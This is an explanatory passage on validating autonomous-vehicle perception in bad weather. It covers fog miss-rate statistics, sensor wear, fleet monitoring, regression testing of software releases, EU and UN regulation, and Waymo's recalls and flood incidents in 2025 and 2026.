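Some researchers use test results to calculate a risk figure. The chain by Salay and colleagues works this way, and *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) turns failure rates of perception and planning into an accident rate. Such a model is useful even when its inputs are rough, because it shows which of them matter most. In the earlier exposure example, halving the misses in fog helps as much as halving them in clear air, although fog accounts for only 1% of encounters, and an engineer could not tell this from average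 scores alone.

The opposing view is that benchmarks can find weaknesses but can't establish how large the risk is. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each perception error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors, so a score that counts all errors equally mostly reflects non-critical ones. Kaul and colleagues offer their measures for finding failures and state that these don't replace tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

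A middle position is to use a robustness score only for comparison, for example to show that a new network is no worse than the old one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that many AI systems lack a certified baseline for such comparisons. If two perception networks are compared in fog, the result supports a safety claim only to the extent that there is evidence the old network was safe in the same fog.

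The second view is closer to the truth for a corruption score on its own. Suppose a team runs 30,000 independent encounters in simulated fog and 300 in real fog, and sees no misses in either. The simulated encounters show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, but only in the simulation, while the real ones show a rate below 1 in 100 on the road. Without strong evidence that the simulation matches real fog, the team can claim only the 1 in 100 rate in its safety case, however many simulated encounters it runs.

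Failing a corruption test is more informative than passing one. If the detector misses people in artificial fog that is known to be easier than real fog, the team has a strong reason to reject the weather limit, even without an estimate of exposure. Corruption tests are also cheap enough to cover thousands of combinations of coats, distances and backgrounds, and the team can use the worst results to decide what to include in the 300 expensive encounters in real fog. It then has to estimate the miss rate from a random sample of ordinary encounters, because a test made up of the hardest cases would overstate it.

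## Keeping the evidence valid after approval

If the team collects its 300 encounters in real fog and an authority accepts the argument, the evidence still covers only one camera, one network version, and the people and streets of one winter. Within a year, the manufacturer may have retrained the network, replaced the camera and moved part of the fleet to a foggier city.

| What changes | What it weakens in the fog argument | How to notice |
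|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Miss rate in fog; threshold of the alarm for unfamiliar images | Repeat the tests for each condition |
| New camera or windscreen | Detection distance; relevance of old recordings | Measure the distance again on a track |
| Dirty, scratched or ageing sensor | Detection distance | Regular checks against a fixed target |
| New city | Share of encounters in fog; resemblance of test streets to real ones | Local weather records and supervised driving |
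| New season | Assumptions about sun angle, clothing and road surface | Separate results for each month |
| Weather worse than any tested | Every claim about that weather | A log of the worst conditions the fleet meets |

Moving to a new city can invalidate the safety argument even if the car hasn't changed. If 1% of pedestrian encounters were foggy in the old city and 4% are foggy in the new one, the same network produces four times as many late tracks in fog. A year without incidents doesn't renew the evidence for fog if the winter was mild and the fleet encountered none.

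### Worn and dirty sensors

In the fog example, the network needs about 17% of a pedestrian's contrast, which is what remains at 30 metres when visibility is 50 metres. A scratched windscreen lowers the contrast further. If *k* is the share of contrast that the worn glass preserves, compared with new glass, the detection distance becomes

*d* = (*V* / 3) × ln(*k* / 0.165)

This gives 30 metres with new glass (*k* = 1), 28 metres with a 10% loss of contrast, and 24 metres with a 30% loss. The car can still stop from 50 km/h within 24 metres, but the camera now takes only three frames, instead of eight, before the pedestrian is 20 metres away. The tracker needs three detections, so missing the pedestrian in one of those frames makes the track late.

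A robotaxi operator can check for this at the depot every morning by photographing a black-and-white board at a fixed distance, with a lamp shining at the windscreen to imitate low sun. If the contrast recovers after cleaning, the problem was dirt. If it stays 15% below its original value, the detection distance in fog is down to about 27 metres, and the operator could replace the glass or lower the car's speed limit in fog. Lidar and radar need similar checks with a reflector at a known distance. Private cars never visit a depot, but the manufacturer can compare the distance at which a car detects a particular road sign with the distances for other cars of the same model.

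### Comparing the fleet's record with the assumptions

A useful event record includes the visibility, rain rate, light level, state of the lens, camera and network versions, the car's speed, and the distance at which it first tracked each person. These details are hard to reconstruct later, as Tesla's trouble identifying its own crashes showed.

A car can log a pedestrian it detected late. If it starts tracking a person at 14 metres, software can work backwards and establish that the person was already there at 20 metres. To find pedestrians the car missed altogether, the team needs a random sample of recordings, which people or a different sensor then label. The sample must be random because recordings that the car saves only after hard braking leave out the pedestrians it never braked for.

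Suppose the safety case was based on 1% of encounters happening in fog and 1 in 1,000 of those having a late track. In six months the fleet records 200,000 encounters, 6,000 of them in fog, with 12 late tracks in fog. Fog is three times as common as assumed and the late-track rate in fog is twice as high, so late tracks in fog are six times as frequent as assumed. If the true late-track rate in fog were 1 in 1,000, the expected number in 6,000 encounters would be 6, and 12 or more would occur only about 2% of the time.

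The team should decide before launch how it will respond to such a result. It might start a review at 10 late tracks, exclude fog at 12, and recalculate the whole risk if the share of encounters in fog passes 2%. If a late track leads to an injury, the operator should restrict the service at once, before investigating, because it can lower a speed limit in minutes, while finding the cause may take weeks.

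Crashes are too rare to serve as the only warning, so regulators are also interested in events that precede them. A European Commission paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, tested warning indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. These indicators would work less well for missed pedestrians, because a car that calculates them from its own perception can't calculate the distance to someone it hasn't detected.

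### Testing each software release in bad weather

A new version of a perception network can perform better on average and still be worse in the conditions that matter most. Here are invented results for an update to a pedestrian detector.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Old version, misses per 10,000 | New version, misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 80% | 2 | 1 |
| Dry night | 15% | 10 | 8 |
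| Rainy day | 4% | 10 | 8 |
| Rainy night | 1% | 50 | 100 |
| All encounters | 100% | 4.0 | 3.3 |

The new version misses 17% fewer people overall but twice as many on rainy nights. As with fog, a test with the usual mix of weather would not reveal this, because only 100 of 10,000 encounters would be on rainy nights. With 3,000 rainy-night encounters, the old version would be expected to miss 15 people and the new one 30, a large enough difference to reveal the problem. If the sensors haven't changed, the team can replay the same recordings through both versions and examine every encounter where the results differ.

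Releasing the update would cut total misses from 40 to 33 per 100,000 encounters, which is a reasonable argument for it. Releasing it and suspending service on rainy nights until the engineers fix the problem would be better, leaving about 23. If the operator can't suspend service, it should keep the old version, because the safety case promised a maximum miss rate in each condition.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a regression of this kind, though with school buses rather than weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. An older feature moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking a stopped school bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Each part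 could pass its own test, so a team needs to test the whole driving system after changing one network.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and a corrected version reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. There were 12 related citations and no collisions. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025.

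A regression that appears only in bad weather can go unnoticed for much longer. School buses run every weekday, but a fleet in California that receives an update in May may not drive on a rainy night until autumn. A gradual rollout in dry weather would not reveal the regression, so the team has to rely on replayed recordings and track tests.

### What manufacturers report and when authorities look again

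The EU's 2022 regulation requires the manufacturer to report every year to the authority that granted the approval, and to show that the system's performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before launch. The manufacturer has one month to report certain occurrences that it needs to remedy. In the fog example, the 12 late tracks contradict the safety case, but a yearly total for all weather could hide them. An authority should therefore ask for the same breakdown by condition that the safety case used.

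UN Regulation 185 also requires monitoring and reporting, and delegates are still working out how parts of this will work. The October 2026 papers on GlobalAutoRegs include European Commission proposals to amend the in-service monitoring provisions. In another paper, the UK asks what a manufacturer must record and report after a vehicle has brought itself to a stop. This matters for weather because a hundred safe stops in front of floods in one morning would show that the fleet had stayed on the road too long, even though there would be no crashes to report.

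UN Regulation No. 156 separately governs software updates. The manufacturer needs an audited process for tracking which software each vehicle runs and for judging whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer notifies the approval authority, which can accept the change based on the documents or ask for further tests. Because the manufacturer makes the initial judgement, the authority may not be told about a retrained network that the manufacturer considers equivalent.

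In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed going further by having authorities audit how a company manages its AI, including data, testing, change control and monitoring, so that they would not have to approve each model update again. This would suit companies that retrain often, because repeating a full approval every few weeks is hardly practical. But a company could follow its process correctly and still release the update in the table above, if the process only required the average to improve. Authorities would need to check that the company has set a limit for each weather condition and blocks releases that exceed it.

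In the United States, no authority approves the original software, so reassessment usually begins with a defect. After a recall, the manufacturer must file eight quarterly reports, followed by three annual ones.

### Waymo and standing water

Seven months before the San Francisco storm, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive onto flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, with nobody inside, had come to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected potentially impassable water and drove on at reduced speed. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file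 an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development.

The interim remedy failed in Atlanta later in May, when cars got stuck in flash floods. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Have To Take A Break In Atlanta* (2026) reports that none of Waymo's operational safety measures had been triggered. Waymo told AJC (2026) that official weather alerts are just one of its inputs. It didn't answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which no forecast would predict. The company then halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

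On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had been tracking it for hours and had scaled back its operations (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026), but some cars were still out. At about 10:20 am one stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Around the same time, a rider elsewhere posted that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half, that it had pulled over about ten times, and that he could no longer reach support.

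*Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that remote staff needed half an hour to get a car into the right-hand lane on Fell Street. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) lists another car as disabled at Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo paused service across the Bay Area at about 11 am and had not resumed by 3 pm.

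### Did the cars misjudge the water or stay out too long?

Cameras and lidar can locate the surface of the water, but they can't show its depth when mud hides the road beneath. A car with a detailed height map could estimate the depth by subtracting the mapped height of the road from the height of the water. If the water's edge is 20 centimetres above the lowest point of the lane, the water at the lowest point is about 20 centimetres deep, unless the flood has washed away the road or lifted a manhole cover.

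In April the car detected the water and responded wrongly. In November the cars on Oak Street and in the rider's account stopped or pulled over, so they had evidently detected something they wouldn't drive through. The Oak Street car may have been unable to tell that its lane was passable, or it may equally have followed a rule to stop for any flooded lane, which would be a natural precaution after the April incident. The best public hint of a perception problem comes from Atlanta, where a rider told AJC that her taxi got stuck while trying to pull over into a flooded car park, but the software may have detected the water and underestimated the danger.

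The evidence for a late withdrawal is stronger. At 11 am Waymo judged the conditions unfit for service, at least 40 minutes after its cars had begun to block streets. If the rider's account is accurate, his car reached its first flooded street between 8:50 and 10:20. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cars had crossed a formal limit, because the recall filing gives no rainfall or water depth at which service must stop.

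Cars also stay on the road after an operator pauses its service. Those with passengers have to finish their trips, and then all of them have to drive back or find somewhere safe to park. If trips take up to 30 minutes and the drive to the depot takes 20, the operator has to stop accepting rides at least 50 minutes before the roads flood. It needs a forecast to do this, because a car's sensors detect the water only when it is already in the car's path.

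Remote support can fail at the same moment. If 300 cars each need five minutes of help a day, that is 25 hours of work, which four people on eight-hour shifts can cover. If 100 of those cars each need half an hour of help within the same hour, the operator needs 50 people. Waymo had already faced this problem in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. According to the Chronicle, 1,600 cars stalled because they needed a human to confirm they could proceed, and the requests overwhelmed the staff. A safety case that counts on remote help in a flood therefore has to assume that most of the fleet will need it at the same time. The UK has suggested that the UN rules may need requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

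Five days after the San Francisco flood, Waymo paused Bay Area service before the weather arrived. The pause began at 4 am on 23 November, and Waymo cited severe forecasts, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing early avoids stranding cars, but it also means shutting down for storms that turn out to be mild. Unnecessary shutdowns are better than stranded cars while the fleet can't yet cope with flooded streets.

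### Extending service to snow and fog

Operators also revise their evidence when they want to drive in more kinds of weather. Waymo (2022) describes collecting weather data with the sensors its cars use for driving, then using the data to check its simulations and define its weather limits. This avoids a common gap in validation, a mismatch between the sensors that record the data and the sensors used on the road.

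Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) sets out a four-step method for extending its system to snow, starting by treating snow as a range of conditions rather than one. It also states that the system "successfully navigates rain, fog, sandstorms, and freezing temperatures". An assessor would need to know how dense the fog was, how fast the cars drove in it and how many pedestrians they tracked late.

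A large fleet can collect snow data quickly, but not necessarily enough of it. If 60 cars each meet 50 pedestrians in a day, they record 3,000 encounters, the number needed to support a limit of 1 miss in 1,000. But all 3,000 come from one snowfall, so they are far from independent. The operator would do better to spread the encounters over many snowfalls and several cities, with a safety driver on board, and to allow driverless service first in the lightest snow.

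Waymo's experience on freeways shows how hard it can be to judge when to end a restriction. After a recall over construction zones, it began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026 with software that recognised such zones better, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November, California barred its cars from freeways again after incidents that included three of them entering an active construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of that month, partly for entering closed freeway lanes. An operator that reopens its service to snow or heavy rain after a fix should keep the old restriction ready and decide in advance how many failures will bring it back.
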